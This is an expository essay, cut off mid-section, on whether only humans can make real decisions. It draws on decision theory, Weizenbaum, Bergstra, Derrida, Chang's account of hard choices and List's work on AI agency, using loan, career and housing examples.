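# Whether real decisions can be made only by humans: agency, originality, responsibility, and the limits they set on machines

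## What does it mean to make a decision?

The claim that only humans can make real decisions is a position in philosophy, theology and law. Its defenders grant that a machine can calculate, rank and select, often faster and more accurately than a person, but they argue that deciding requires an agent who can originate something and answer for it afterwards. The claim matters in practice because lenders, hospitals, public offices and armies use software whose output determines what happens to people. A legislature that accepts the claim has a reason to keep a person in the process.

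The dispute is decades older than current artificial intelligence (AI). Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary of the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's 1976 book of that name, reports his view that AI might be possible but that computers should never make important decisions. Three years after the book, the philosopher James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, asked readers to take seriously the possibility that computers might become "full-fledged decision makers" on matters of human welfare, and perhaps to a limited extent already were. He wanted empirical study of what computers do, and with what effects, to be a significant part of the assessment. Pope Francis (2024), in *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia*, told G7 leaders that decision-making "must always be left to the human person".

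These writers do not all mean the same thing by "decision". Some machines plainly make decisions in a thin sense of the word, but most of the argument is about a fuller sense.

### The thin sense

In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, a decision has four parts: a list of options, a probability for each way the world might turn out, a value for each result, and a rule for choosing. The most familiar rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by the probability of that result.

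Take a lender with one application to settle and two options, to approve or to refuse. If the lender approves and the borrower repays, the loan earns 1,200. If the borrower defaults, the lender loses 6,000. Refusing earns nothing and loses nothing. Write p for the probability of default, and the expected value of approving is

(1 − p) × 1,200 − p × 6,000 = 1,200 − 7,200p

The lender's expected value is above zero whenever p, the chance of default, is below 1,200/7,200, or about 16.7%. For an applicant with a 12% chance of default, the expected value is 336, so the lender approves the loan. At 20% it is −240, so the lender refuses.

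The decision here depends on the rule of choice. The maximin rule picks the option whose worst result is least bad. The worst result of lending is a loss of 6,000, while refusing loses nothing, so a lender who followed this rule would turn away both applicants and anyone else with any chance of default.

In the thin sense, anything that selects one option from several on the basis of information and a goal or ranking makes a decision. A person with a pencil can do this, and so can a spreadsheet. *Making Choices Rational*, an article in the *Weizenbaum Journal*, traces the decision models of both organisation theory and AI to social ideas that portray decisions as rational, information-processing calculations in the service of set ends. It also argues that these models are performative, meaning that they shape how organisations and AI systems later make decisions as well as describing how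 decisions are made.

### How software reaches an output

A lender can hand the selection to software in several ways, and the route from application to output differs a good deal between them.

In a rule-based program, people write the conditions in advance. The lender's staff might write rules that refuse anyone who missed a payment in the past year or whose repayments would exceed a third of their income, and approve everyone else. The program checks the conditions in order and stops at the first that applies. The same application always produces the same output, and anyone who can read the code can trace a refusal to a particular line. The program does not use a probability of default, though the people who wrote the rules may have had one in mind.

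A trained scoring model replaces the written conditions with numbers that a training procedure finds. Developers collect past loans with known outcomes and describe each by features such as income, existing debt and missed payments. In logistic regression, one of the simplest such models, the program multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and a constant to get a score z, and converts the score into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the recorded defaults as closely as possible. For a new applicant, a score of −2 gives a default probability of about 12%, and a score of −1.39 gives about 20%. The model produces only this probability. Whether the loan is approved depends on the cut-off of one in six, which somebody derived from the two amounts. People also choose the features and the past data, but not the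 individual weights. In models with millions of weights, even the developers may struggle to explain a particular score.

The core of a language-model agent is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Further training shifts those probabilities towards answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly. To produce a reply, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Ordinary software turns the model into an agent by supplying an instruction, such as to process a loan application under the bank's policy, and a set of tools, such as a search of the credit file or a command that records an approval. When the model's output contains a tool request, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the cycle repeats until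 the output contains a final answer. The agent might call the scoring model, follow up an odd entry in a bank statement and draft a letter to the applicant. The text may or may not include the expected-value sum. Because the program usually picks tokens partly at random, two runs on the same application can end differently.

All of these systems are agents in the technical sense that the philosopher Irina Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, takes from a standard AI textbook. They map a sequence of perceptions to actions, and their goals come from outside. The language-model agent stretches this definition somewhat because it works out intermediate steps that nobody listed, but the bank still gives it its initial instruction. There is therefore little reason to dispute that machines decide in the thin sense, and rule-based systems did so long before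 anyone trained a language model.

### What the sum leaves out

In the loan case, somebody at the bank chose the figures of 1,200 and 6,000, and the verdict depends on them. If the bank put the loss on default at 3,600, perhaps because it expected to recover more of the money, the break-even point would move to 25%. Lending to the applicant with a 20% risk of default would then bring an expected gain of 240, so the same person would get the loan. The figure of 6,000 also counts only the lender's loss from a default, not the borrower's. The calculation omits options that nobody listed, such as a smaller loan or a guarantor, and it leaves open whether the bank should lend on such terms at all.

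Some applicants are exceptions. Suppose the applicant at 20% missed three payments, all while she was in hospital. A loan officer might set her score aside. A programmer could add a variable for illness, but somebody first has to see that illness matters here, and how much, and the bank's existing rules do not settle that. Exercising judgement means settling a question like this by weighing what matters in the case, when no given rule or measure settles it.

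If the bank refuses her anyway, she can ask why. A printout of her score shows where the output came from, but not why the bank thinks one in six is a fair cutoff, or who will reconsider it if it is not. She needs someone answerable, meaning someone from whom she can demand reasons. Being answerable in this way is different from being liable to pay compensation or suffer a penalty.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, written at New York University's Center for Bioethics, Frank DeVita similarly divides every high-stakes decision into a factual and a moral dimension. The factual dimension is information about the situation, such as the diagnosis, prognosis and test results in medicine. The moral dimension concerns how people treat one another and what they owe. He argues that a physician sorting the injured after a pile-up moves back and forth between the two, revising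 her interim conclusions in response to new facts and new claims on her attention. In the loan case, the probability of default belongs to the factual dimension, and most of what the applicant might complain about belongs to the moral one.

People who reserve deciding for humans mean a decision in the full sense, which is a selection made by an agent who can originate it and answer for it. This requires agency, originality and responsibility. Agency means that somebody with aims and some view of the situation acts, rather than a process merely producing a result. Originality means that the decider contributes something that did not simply come from its makers, instructions or sources, as the loan officer does when she is the first to see that a hospital stay changes the case. Responsibility means that the decider can give reasons for the selection and properly take the credit or blame for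 it.

Plenty of human office work falls short of deciding in the full sense. A clerk who compares a score with a cut-off and stamps the form did not set the amounts, may have no power to make exceptions, and will refer complaints to a manager. If every decision required setting the rules, being able to make exceptions and answering complaints, the clerk would not be deciding either. Defenders of the distinction can reply that the requirements concern what an agent is able to do. The clerk could notice the hospital stay, object to the policy or refuse to stamp the form, and a manager could fairly ask why she did not. This is a good reply, but it makes the distinction depend on abilities the clerk may never use at work, and the question becomes whether a program could have them.

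### Deciding, choosing and "decision taking"

Writers who agree that there are two activities here can seem to contradict each other because they use "decide" and "choose" in opposite ways. In Just Tech's account of Weizenbaum, deciding is a computational activity that a programmer can ultimately write down, while choosing is a human capacity that comes from judgement. Francis reverses the words. In his address, a machine makes a "technical choice" among possibilities based on set criteria or statistical inference, whereas human beings not only choose but "in their hearts are capable of deciding", which calls for practical evaluation and the practical wisdom that Greek philosophers called phronesis. So "computers can decide but not choose" and "computers can choose but not decide" are nearly the same opinion.

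Neither usage is consistent, even within a single page. According to the summary, Weizenbaum also warns against letting computers make important *decisions*, even though he uses that word for what computers do. Francis accepts that machines choose, but then insists that no machine should ever "choose" to take a human life.

Jan Bergstra, a computer scientist at the University of Amsterdam, treats a decision as an action at a time and place by an agent who is responsible for it. *Informatics Perspectives on Decision Taking* (Bergstra, 2011) separates this action from its outcome, which is a lasting record of what the agent decided, and from the effects that follow when someone carries the outcome out. In the shorter definition in *Decision Taking versus Action Determination* (Bergstra, 2012), a decision taker acts in a specified role, with explicit intentions and an explicit expectation of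 how the decision will serve them. The act produces a tangible piece of information, such as a signed contract. Other people then act on that information because of the issuer's role, without the decision taker having to do anything further.

He contrasts this with "action determination", which is working out what to do next and then doing it. A driver who sees a traffic light turn red must work out whether to brake hard, brake gently or drive on. A customer who isn't being served must work out whether to keep waiting. Neither records a conclusion before acting, and nobody else acts because of the driver's official position.

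Much of what people ordinarily call deciding fails Bergstra's test. He doubts that animals take decisions, and he does not count national elections as decisions either. Bergstra (2012), in *Decision Taking as a Service*, argues that a small board in open discussion can have intentions as a group, but that nobody can infer a common intention from the result of a mass vote. He also classes picking an item from a fixed menu as choice rather than decision. This seems to exclude the loan case, which has only two options, yet Bergstra treats granting or refusing permission on request as a model case of a decision. The two positions are consistent if selecting and issuing are separate acts. In his example, a committee chooses among the candidates for a job, and a higher body then takes the decision to appoint. By the same logic, the scoring model and its cut-off can choose "approve", but the decision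 happens when someone with authority to bind the bank issues the approval. Bergstra concedes that his positions depend on a "sufficiently exotic" definition, and few people will want to stop saying that voters or drivers decide. Separating selecting from issuing is still useful, because the difference is easy to miss when people speak of "the decision".

Bergstra concludes that decision taking is an advanced feature for artificial agents, "though not an inaccessible feature", even though he titles his section "Software agents choose without deciding". He gives two reasons why it is not a prominent part of what such agents do. First, it requires the agent to keep explicit intentions, expectations and recorded outcomes, which designers could build in but which intelligent behaviour does not need. Second, it requires a role that gives the outcome weight with others, and he finds it hard to imagine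 an artificial agent in such a role unless it impersonates a human who holds it.

One of the two obstacles has weakened since 2012. When a language-model agent writes out a plan, states what it expects to follow and records an approval that a payment system then acts on, it produces the kind of record he describes, whether or not writing about an intention amounts to having one. Better engineering does not supply the other, authority, which depends on what banks, legislatures and the public are prepared to grant.

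### Cannot, do not, should not

Someone who denies that machines make real decisions may be making any of three claims, which support each other less than they seem to. The conceptual claim is that machines cannot decide, whatever their design, because of what deciding is. The empirical claim is that present machines do not decide, because they lack something that deciding requires. The normative claim is that machines should not make certain decisions, or any at all, whether or not they can.

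The conceptual claim that machines cannot decide implies the empirical claim that the systems in use do not decide only if those systems are machines of the kind the argument describes. Suppose a philosopher shows that nothing can decide if it merely follows rules that people wrote for it. It follows that the lender's rule-based program cannot decide. The same conclusion applies to the scoring model, whose weights nobody wrote, only if training is also a way of writing rules.

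Inferring "cannot" from "do not" is harder than the reverse. DeVita is careful about this inference in part of his paper. He lists familiar faults of large language models, including invented facts, flattery of the user and opaque reasoning, and grants that if engineers can fix these with time, they are temporary hurdles rather than objections in principle. He bases his case for a permanent limit on the claim that moral knowledge grows out of social experience that artificial agents cannot have. Yet he also cites a poisoning, a suicide and a killing in which chatbots allegedly played a part, and concludes from them that artificial agents are incapable of responding to what matters ethically in a conversation. Such cases are evidence about how particular products behaved at the time and whether anyone should rely on those products, but they cannot show what no future system could do.

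Even if machines cannot make decisions in the full sense, it does not follow that they should be forbidden to settle matters that people now decide. A traffic light does not decide anything in the full sense and never will, yet hardly anyone concludes that a police officer should stand at every junction. Football teams let a coin toss settle who kicks off. An incapacity is a reason to forbid only if the matter calls for a decision in the full sense, and people disagree about which matters do. Many would say that a credit score is enough for a small overdraft, while sending someone to prison is a much harder case. The claim that machines should not make certain decisions also does not depend on their being unable to make them. A judge is able to decide her brother's case but must not do so. Similarly, someone who thought that machines would one day decide as well as any human could still hold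 that they should not sentence people.

Francis's address does not separate its conceptual claim, that machines can only choose, from its normative claim, that deciding should be left to people. If the first is true, the second seems unnecessary. The address contains an answer to this objection, though Francis does not present it as one. People can let machines' choices replace decisions they ought to make themselves, and he warns against dooming them to depend on those choices. This danger arises when people stop deciding, even if machines never decide anything. To reach his conclusion, he adds a premise about value, that human dignity depends on keeping proper human control over what the programs choose.

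### Whether "human" names a species

"Only humans can decide" may be a claim about the species *Homo sapiens*, or it may use "human" as shorthand for a set of capacities that, as far as anyone knows, only human beings have. The two readings differ in the case of infants, who belong to the species but cannot make decisions in the full sense. Belonging to the species is therefore not enough to make decisions, though it is harder to say whether it is necessary.

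Most definitions of a decision do not require the decision maker to be human. Bergstra's conditions are a role, intentions, expectations and a record. Accordingly, Bergstra writes that where a decision must come faster than people can manage, some machine or software agent will have to take the role of decision maker. Spiegel reports a philosophical notion of agency much stronger than the textbook one, on which an agent has goals of its own and has deliberated about its intentions before acting. But as she states the philosophers' position, artificial agents lack agency only until they can deliberate about and evaluate goals they have set themselves, so they are excluded because they lack a capacity, not because they aren't human. She sees no evidence that any AI is autonomous in the sense of being responsible for what it does. She also doubts that the boundary between autonomy and automatic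 operation is absolute, since learning systems already run more independently of their programmers than a coffee machine does.

On the capacity reading, the claim that only humans decide is partly a claim about who has the capacities now, so it could become false. Anyone who thinks it holds for every possible machine has to argue either that no machine could acquire the capacities or that being human adds something to a decision that the capacities alone do not.

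## Is working out the best answer the same as deciding?

A traveller who looks up the timetable and finds that only one train will get her to a funeral on time has very little left to decide. Many writers generalise from cases like this and hold that a decision begins where calculation ends. If someone can work out the answer to a question, they argue, the question does not call for a decision, and since machines do nothing but work things out, no machine could ever acquire the capacity to decide. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

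1. Whoever reaches an answer by following a procedure that settles the question has calculated the answer and has not decided it.
2. A machine reaches all its answers by following procedures.
3. Therefore a machine never decides anything.

The conclusion does not follow yet, because a machine can follow a procedure on a question that the procedure does not settle. A program that ranks job applicants by the length of their surnames can follow its instructions perfectly without settling who should get the job. For the argument to work, a defender must add that a machine can only respond to an open question by replacing it with a closed one, such as whose surname is longest. The main versions of the argument differ over what this replacement leaves out.

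### Where calculation runs out

The English economist G. L. S. Shackle thought that working out the best answer leaves out the uncertainty of the future. In *Decision, Order and Time in Human Affairs* (1961), he argued that choice would be empty if people knew every consequence of every act, since they would only have to pick the best one, and powerless if acts had no foreseeable effects. He placed decision between these extremes, under what he called bounded uncertainty, where the decider has to imagine what might happen and can never show that the list of possibilities is complete. Shackle therefore thought of a decision as a new beginning, which adds something to history that earlier events did not contain. The lender's calculation assumed only two possible results, repayment and default. A bank that lends to a new kind of business has no such list until someone thinks of what could go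 wrong. An expected-value calculation therefore cannot supply its own inputs, but this does not show that only a person can supply them, since a language model can list twenty ways for a business to fail, whether or not that counts as originating anything.

In his lecture "Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics" (1991), Heinz von Foerster, a physicist and one of the founders of cybernetics, held that people can decide only questions that are in principle undecidable. This sounds like a paradox because it uses "decide" in two senses. Logicians call a question decidable when a fixed method is sure to answer it, such as whether 3,396,714 is divisible by two. Anyone who adopts the rules of arithmetic has already accepted the answer. When the rules don't settle the answer, people are free to choose one, and von Foerster concluded that they are then responsible for their choice.

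The French philosopher Jacques Derrida found the same gap between calculating and deciding in law, even though law is full of rules. In "Force of Law" (1990), he argued that a judge who merely applied a statute would be a calculating machine, while a judge who ignored it would not be deciding according to law. A just decision must follow the rule and also reaffirm it for the case at hand, because no rule can guarantee in advance that it will fit. Derrida called this the ordeal of the undecidable, and thought a ruling that skipped it would only carry out a programme. He held that judges should calculate as far as they can, but that the decision is still a further step. A loan officer who asks whether payments missed in hospital should count faces a small version of the same problem.

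Unlike Shackle, von Foerster and Derrida, who look for the limit in the question, Weizenbaum looked for it in whoever gives the answer. *The Limits of Computation*, an article about his ELIZA chatbot, quotes a passage from his 1976 book in which he grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may get some of them right. He objects that they would always make them "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He borrowed part of this idea from Hannah Arendt, who had written that government policymakers calculated where they should have judged. Fuchs-Kittowski (2023), in *Against the Power of Computers and the Destruction of Reason*, connects the objection to ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist. When psychologists proposed using the program with patients, Weizenbaum called it cheating, because therapy requires understanding the client's particular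 situation, which a computer without feelings cannot do.

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith made this idea more precise in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He called what computers do "reckoning" and reserved "judgement" for deliberation that is committed to the world itself as well as to a representation of it. A system that reckons can classify a scan, but to judge, it would also have to distinguish the scan from the patient's actual lung and care when the scan misrepresented the lung. Smith claimed that the systems of 2019 could not do this and that the methods then in use were not leading to systems that could, though he did not claim that no machine ever would. This is an empirical claim that needs checking again as the systems change.

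### The Vatican's version

The Catholic Church has brought the argument to the widest audience. Besides contrasting choosing with deciding, Pope Francis told the G7 leaders that algorithms can examine only what people have put into numbers. His example was software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. The program predicts the risk of reoffending from categories such as the type of offence and behaviour in prison. Francis thinks a machine cannot take into account that people develop and can surprise others by what they do. That claim is doubtful as it stands, because a forecast of a 30% chance of reoffending already allows for surprise in either direction. But the forecast leaves out what a court owes to someone who may yet change, and Francis comes closer to this point when he adds that an ethical decision considers values and the duties that follow from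 them, as well as outcomes.

*Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, makes a similar case at greater length. It holds that AI works only within a logical and mathematical framework, whereas human intelligence grows through bodily life. It adds that people can learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset in ways that no device working solely with data can match. The note says that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which leaves open whether it could in the future, but a few paragraphs later it says without qualification that only the human being is truly a moral agent.

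The Vatican's note is more tentative about whether machines merely follow instructions than its conclusions suggest. The Vatican accepts that AI systems can adapt to new situations, offer solutions their programmers did not foresee and reach results by steps that people cannot reconstruct, but insists that they pursue goals humans gave them, through processes designers set up. Pope Leo XIV concedes more in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), where he says that developers "cultivate" these systems more than they build them.

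That concession weakens the premise that machines reach their answers by following procedures. Unlike a rule-based program, a trained model has no written instruction behind each refusal. A defender can reply that training is a procedure and that running the network is only arithmetic. This is true, but "following a procedure" then means little more than that the output comes from a process with regular laws, and the same may be true of a human brain. Whether people are free despite this is a separate dispute. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* can still distinguish people from machines, because it attributes the freedom of the will to a soul that transcends the material world. Readers who do not share that belief need another reason to think that people can do more with an open question than machines can.

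### Two careers and a small raise

The philosopher Ruth Chang has made the best-developed attempt to supply one. In *Hard Choices*, she describes a choice as hard when one option is better in some relevant respects, the other is better in others, and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. She thinks many such options are "on a par", meaning that neither is better, but they are not equally good either.

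Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, applies her main argument to someone choosing between work as an accountant and work as a musician, where the only things that matter are financial security and artistic pleasure. The accounting job is better for security and the music job for pleasure. Suppose that after careful thought she judges neither job better overall. An employer then offers a second accounting job, identical except that it pays $500 a year more. The argument runs as follows:

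1. The accounting job is neither better nor worse than the music job.
2. The accounting job with the raise is better than the accounting job without it.
3. The accounting job with the raise is not better than the music job.
4. If the two original jobs were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, so the job with the raise would be better than the music job. Step 3 denies this, so the original jobs are not equally good.

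It follows that neither original job is better than the other, nor are they equally good. People who find step 3 plausible have probably been in a similar position. An extra $500 does not usually settle the choice for a would-be musician torn between two lives.

The obvious objection is that one job really is better and she does not know which. Chang answers with a case where ignorance seems impossible. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and neither tastes better to her. Whipped cream improves the pie, but it still does not taste better to her than the sorbet. She is the authority on how things taste to her at that moment, so she is not missing a fact that would settle the comparison. Chang argues that weightier choices require only practical certainty, meaning enough confidence to act given the stakes, and that people can sometimes be practically certain that no option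 is best.

Another objection is that "better career" is simply vague, like "bald", and that people mistake this vagueness for a fourth relation. In a reply to critics, Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness, so she argues against vagueness separately. She also has to show that the two jobs are comparable at all. *Modeling Parity and Incomparability* (Rabinowicz, 2007) sets out her argument. It starts with a wretched job in music that is plainly worse than the accounting job, and therefore comparable with it. The music job is then improved in one respect at a time, such as slightly higher pay or a better orchestra, until it becomes the good music job. No single small improvement should make two comparable things incomparable, so the good job must be comparable too. Rabinowicz notes that this reasoning is worryingly similar to the puzzle of the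 heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. The existence of parity therefore remains in dispute, though the experience it describes is common.

Kozlovski concludes that people who expect AI to outdo human deciders presuppose that one option must always be better than, worse than or equal to the other, as with weights on a scale. He is right about any system that gives each option a single score. Two scores are either equal or one is higher. If neither job scores higher, both have the same score, perhaps 70. The raise lifts the accounting job to 70.1, which puts it ahead of the music job. Any improvement, however small, breaks the tie, so a single score cannot represent parity.

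Ranges do better. If the accounting job and the music job each have a range from 60 to 80, and an option counts as better only when its whole range lies above the other's, then neither job is better. Raising the accounting job's range to 62–82 doesn't change that, as parity requires. But the same rule implies that the improved accounting job is no better than the original, because those ranges also overlap. Counting an option as better when both ends of its range are higher would fix this, but the improved accounting job would then also count as better than the music job, which has the same range as the original accounting job.

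The solution is to keep track of where the ranges come from. Suppose accounting scores 80 for security and 60 for pleasure, and music scores 60 and 80. A slightly better accounting job, with higher pay and an evening off each week to play music, scores 82 and 62. The overall score depends on the weight a person gives to security, w, and to pleasure, 1 − w.

| Weight on security | Accounting | Improved accounting | Music |
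|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64 | 66 | 76 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 72 | 70 |
| 0.8 | 76 | 78 | 64 |

As w goes from 0 to 1, the scores for the original accounting job and the music job each cover exactly the range 60–80, and those for the improved accounting job cover 62–82. The improved accounting job beats the original by two points at every weight, but it beats the music job only if 62 + 20w is greater than 80 − 20w, or w is above 0.45. If reasonable people may use weights on either side of 0.45, neither the accounting job nor the music job is better, and the improvement has not changed this.

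Rabinowicz argues that ranges alone are unfit for the purpose and proposes a more general model of this kind, in which one thing is better than another if every rationally permissible ordering of preferences puts it higher. *Interval Values and Rational Choice* (2018) raises the separate difficulty that representing values as ranges of numbers conflicts with some deeply held intuitions about rational choice. Chang would accept the table as an illustration at most, because she doubts that such values share a common unit.

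A programmer could put the table into software in an afternoon. The program would try every weight, find that neither job wins under all of them, and report that the question is open. So Kozlovski is wrong that machine decision-making has to assume a best answer or a tie, because software can detect when its own calculation doesn't settle the question.

### What selects when the scores do not

Somebody still has to take one of the jobs. Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, argue that people have a way of going on from here that AI lacks. They look at ensembles, which are groups of neural networks that developers train separately for the same task and that then vote on the answer. When a photograph gets as many votes for "dog" as for "cat", the ensemble needs a tie-breaker. Swanepoel and Corks sort the usual methods into four kinds:

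- Logic: the ensemble answers "dog" if dogs were more common in the training pictures.
- Mathematics: it compares the networks' average confidence, or finds the known picture that most resembles the new one.
- An arbitrary rule: it follows whichever tied network has the lowest number in the code, so the same tie always ends the same way.
- Randomness: it draws a number, and the same tie may end differently next time.

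Swanepoel and Corks then imagine two equally suitable candidates for a job. A human manager rereads their files, finds no reason to prefer either, and chooses one because that candidate belonged to a debating club. They consider this agency "to the fullest extent", though it may look arbitrary to an observer, because the manager has made the debating club her reason by an act of will. In their view, an ensemble can count, compare or draw lots, but it cannot adopt a consideration as its reason because it lacks a self. They argue that an agent chooses partly to make sense to itself, and a classifier has no "I" for its choices to make sense to.

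The example does not support all of this. If debating matters for the job, the manager already had a reason to prefer the debater and overlooked it. If it does not matter, the rejected candidate has a fair complaint and might well have preferred a coin toss. A tied vote also differs from parity, because one more vote would break the tie. The question in the photograph has a correct answer that does not depend on what anyone cares about, so a tie there reflects poor evidence. The four methods also describe classifiers, whereas a language-model agent choosing between the candidates can write that it prefers the debater because the post involves public speaking, and then act on what it wrote. It is disputed whether the agent has thereby made the consideration its own, and a list of tie-breaking methods for classifiers cannot settle that. Swanepoel and Corks claim only that "current tie-breaking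 mechanisms" fall short.

### Settled by reasons or arbitrary

A sceptic can argue, against anyone who thinks deciding goes beyond calculation, that it involves nothing only a human could do. If reasons settle a choice, someone could in principle write down those reasons and how they weigh against one another, and a machine could work out the result. If reasons do not settle it, the choice is arbitrary, and a machine can choose at random as well as anyone.

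Some philosophers deny that reasons can always be written down. DeVita thinks that the mixture of fact and morality in high-stakes decisions is "too complex to compute". He also describes the opposing view of Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg, whose test case is the allocation of donor kidneys. They would survey people about which features of patients matter, such as age, health and time on the waiting list, remove those that reflect bias, such as race, and train a system on the corrected judgements while giving it ethical rules. The system would not need a complete list of reasons, because training could pick up patterns that the people surveyed cannot state. Complexity is therefore a weak basis for a permanent limit on machines. Weizenbaum's objection is stronger, because even if the system ranked patients as a wise physician would, he could say that it had reproduced her conclusions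 without having her grounds for them.

The sceptic's case about settled choices also exposes a fault in the original argument. Suppose a woman with appendicitis learns that she will probably die without an operation and almost certainly recover with one, and she consents. If a procedure that settles the question leaves nothing to decide, as the original argument assumes, then she has not decided anything. Yet a surgeon who operated without asking, because the answer was obvious, would have taken a decision away from her. Working out what is best is different from deciding to do it, even when the best option is clear. Likewise, the traveller still had to decide to go to the funeral.

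Chang's reply concerns choices that reasons leave open. In a 2009 essay that Swanepoel and Corks quote, she imagines someone torn between philosophy and life as a trapeze artist. The person's given reasons, which come from the world or from her desires, don't settle the choice. She can then commit herself to her secret love of sequins and so make it a reason that favours the trapeze. A coin toss would have left her reasons as they were. After the commitment, she has more reason to join the circus than to stay in the library, and she has helped make herself the kind of person for whom sequins count. She can do this only when her given reasons don't settle the choice, so nobody can make a bad option good just by willing it.

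A critic will ask why she committed herself to the sequins and not to the pleasures of scholarship. If she had a reason, her given reasons had not run out, and if she had none, the commitment itself was arbitrary. Defenders of Chang can accept that nothing required this commitment and still deny that it resembles a coin toss. Someone who tosses a coin can toss it again tomorrow without inconsistency, but someone who has committed herself to the circus has a reason to practise in the morning and to turn down a slightly better post in philosophy. This seems right about how commitments work, though it means that committing differs from picking mostly in what follows the choice.

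A machine could reproduce much of what follows from a commitment. It could use the table to compare the two careers, find that they are on a par, draw a weight at random, say 0.3 on security, and then store that weight and apply it to later choices. The music job would now score 74 and the accounting job 66. The improved accounting job would score 68, so the machine would turn it down. Its later choices would be consistent, and it could cite the stored weight in support of each. Someone who watched only its behaviour would find it hard to say how this differs from a commitment to music.

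The agent seems to fall short of deciding because it does not care about music and nothing goes badly for it if it picks the wrong life. Swanepoel and Corks would add that it has no self to shape. These are serious objections, but they are about whether the machine is an agent with concerns of its own, not about calculation. Computing would not stop a machine with such concerns from committing itself, and a machine without them would fail to decide even when the answer was obvious.

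Kozlovski objects to using machines here, whatever they can do. He agrees that it would be easy to write an algorithm that picks a career, but says that a person who obeyed it would give up the power to shape her own identity. In hard choices, he writes, "we are not detectives but authors". The same reasoning applies to a father who chooses his daughter's career for her. He can decide in every sense of the word, but the decision was hers to make. Kozlovski's objection is a reason for people to keep certain choices for themselves. It gives little guidance on choices that someone else must make for them anyway, such as who receives a kidney.

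### How many human decisions would pass?

If deciding requires that calculation has run out, the number of decisions people make depends on how often that happens. Swanepoel and Corks think that reasons "almost always" favour one option and that ties are rare. On that estimate, people who meet the test do so only occasionally, and nearly everything else they call deciding is working things out. Chang thinks hard choices are everywhere. Her examples in *Featured Philosopher* (Chang 2015) range from her own choice between philosophy and law to a breakfast choice between bran cereal, which is healthier, and a chocolate doughnut, which tastes far better. But few people commit themselves to anything when they choose breakfast. As Swanepoel and Corks read her, Chang does not object to simply picking when little is at stake, such as chicken or fish on a flight. That leaves important choices between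 options on a par in which the person commits herself instead of drifting, copying a friend or taking whichever offer came first, and there may not be many of these in a lifetime.

Derrida's test is stricter still. He doubted that anyone could be sure a decision had been made, since a judge who believes she has decided afresh may have followed a rule or been moved by some cause without noticing. If he is right, people cannot use the test to distinguish human rulings from mechanical ones, because they cannot tell which human rulings pass.

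A defender can reply, as with the clerk who stamps loan forms, that a person decides if they could have treated the question as open. This still counts most human choices as decisions, including the patient's consent to her operation, but it gives up the claim that calculating an answer is incompatible with deciding. It also means looking for the decision at the point where the question is open. Suppose a town council allocates public housing by points and has to choose how many points overcrowding should earn compared with years on the waiting list. No procedure settles that, and reasonable councillors will disagree. Once they have voted, finding the family with the most points is arithmetic, whether a clerk or a program does it. If the points do not fit a family's situation, the question is open again, and replacing the program with a clerk will help that family only if the clerk may depart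 from the list.

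## Can a machine be an agent that chooses?

A housing clerk who departs from the points list might want to get a family of six out of one room and believe that moving them up the list will achieve it. Most philosophers think that such a desire and belief make the difference between an action and a mere movement. If the clerk's sleeve catches the keyboard and moves the family up by accident, they gain just as much, but she has not acted. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) sets out the common view that agency is the capacity for intentional action, and that an action is intentional when the agent's mental states cause it. A machine would therefore have intentional agency if it had states that worked as beliefs and desires, and if those states caused its behaviour.

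Nobody can point to a belief inside a computer or a brain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed starting from behaviour instead. An observer who takes what he called the intentional stance assumes that a thing has certain beliefs and desires, works out what it would sensibly do given them, and checks whether it does so. Dennett counted a thing as an intentional system if this method produces many useful predictions.

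Many people find this too easy, because it seems to make agency depend on who is looking. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) keeps Dennett's method but treats its success as evidence of agency rather than as what makes something an agent. Similarly, a driving licence is good evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't what makes her able to drive.

### Three conditions and a test

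List uses "free will" in a modest sense. He has in mind what a judge looks for when she distinguishes a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker, and judges do not ask whether the accused could break the laws of nature. He sets three conditions:

- Intentional agency: the entity acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs (representations of how things are) and desires (representations of how things should be, or rankings of outcomes).
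- Alternative possibilities: there are several courses of action it could take.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

Causal control involves two "what if" conditions. The agent would not have acted without the intention, and with it, the agent would also have acted in similar circumstances. A loan officer's intention to refuse an applicant meets both. She would not have refused if she had not intended to, and she would still have refused if the application had arrived a day later. The exact state of her brain does not meet the first condition, because she would still have intended to refuse, and done so, if a few neurons had fired differently. Her intention therefore explains the refusal better than the exact state of her brain does, although the intention depends on her neurons.

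List's test for whether a machine is an agent that chooses is whether the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as one. List (2024), a discussion draft of *Can AI systems have free will?*, required that treating the system as a choosing agent be "explanatorily indispensable". The later version requires only that it be clearly better than the alternatives. An observer with unlimited time and a complete physics might be able to predict people's behaviour without mentioning what they want, in which case nobody would pass the stricter test. The relaxed test depends on what investigators can manage in practice, and it is odd for a capacity to depend on that. List can reply that only our evidence for the capacity does.

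### From the thermostat to the loan officer

A thermostat "believes" that the room is at 17 degrees and "wants" it to be at 20, so it "chooses" to turn on the heating. This description correctly predicts its behavior, but so does a description of a sensor and a switch, which is simpler and leaves nothing out, so the thermostat does not qualify as an agent that chooses.

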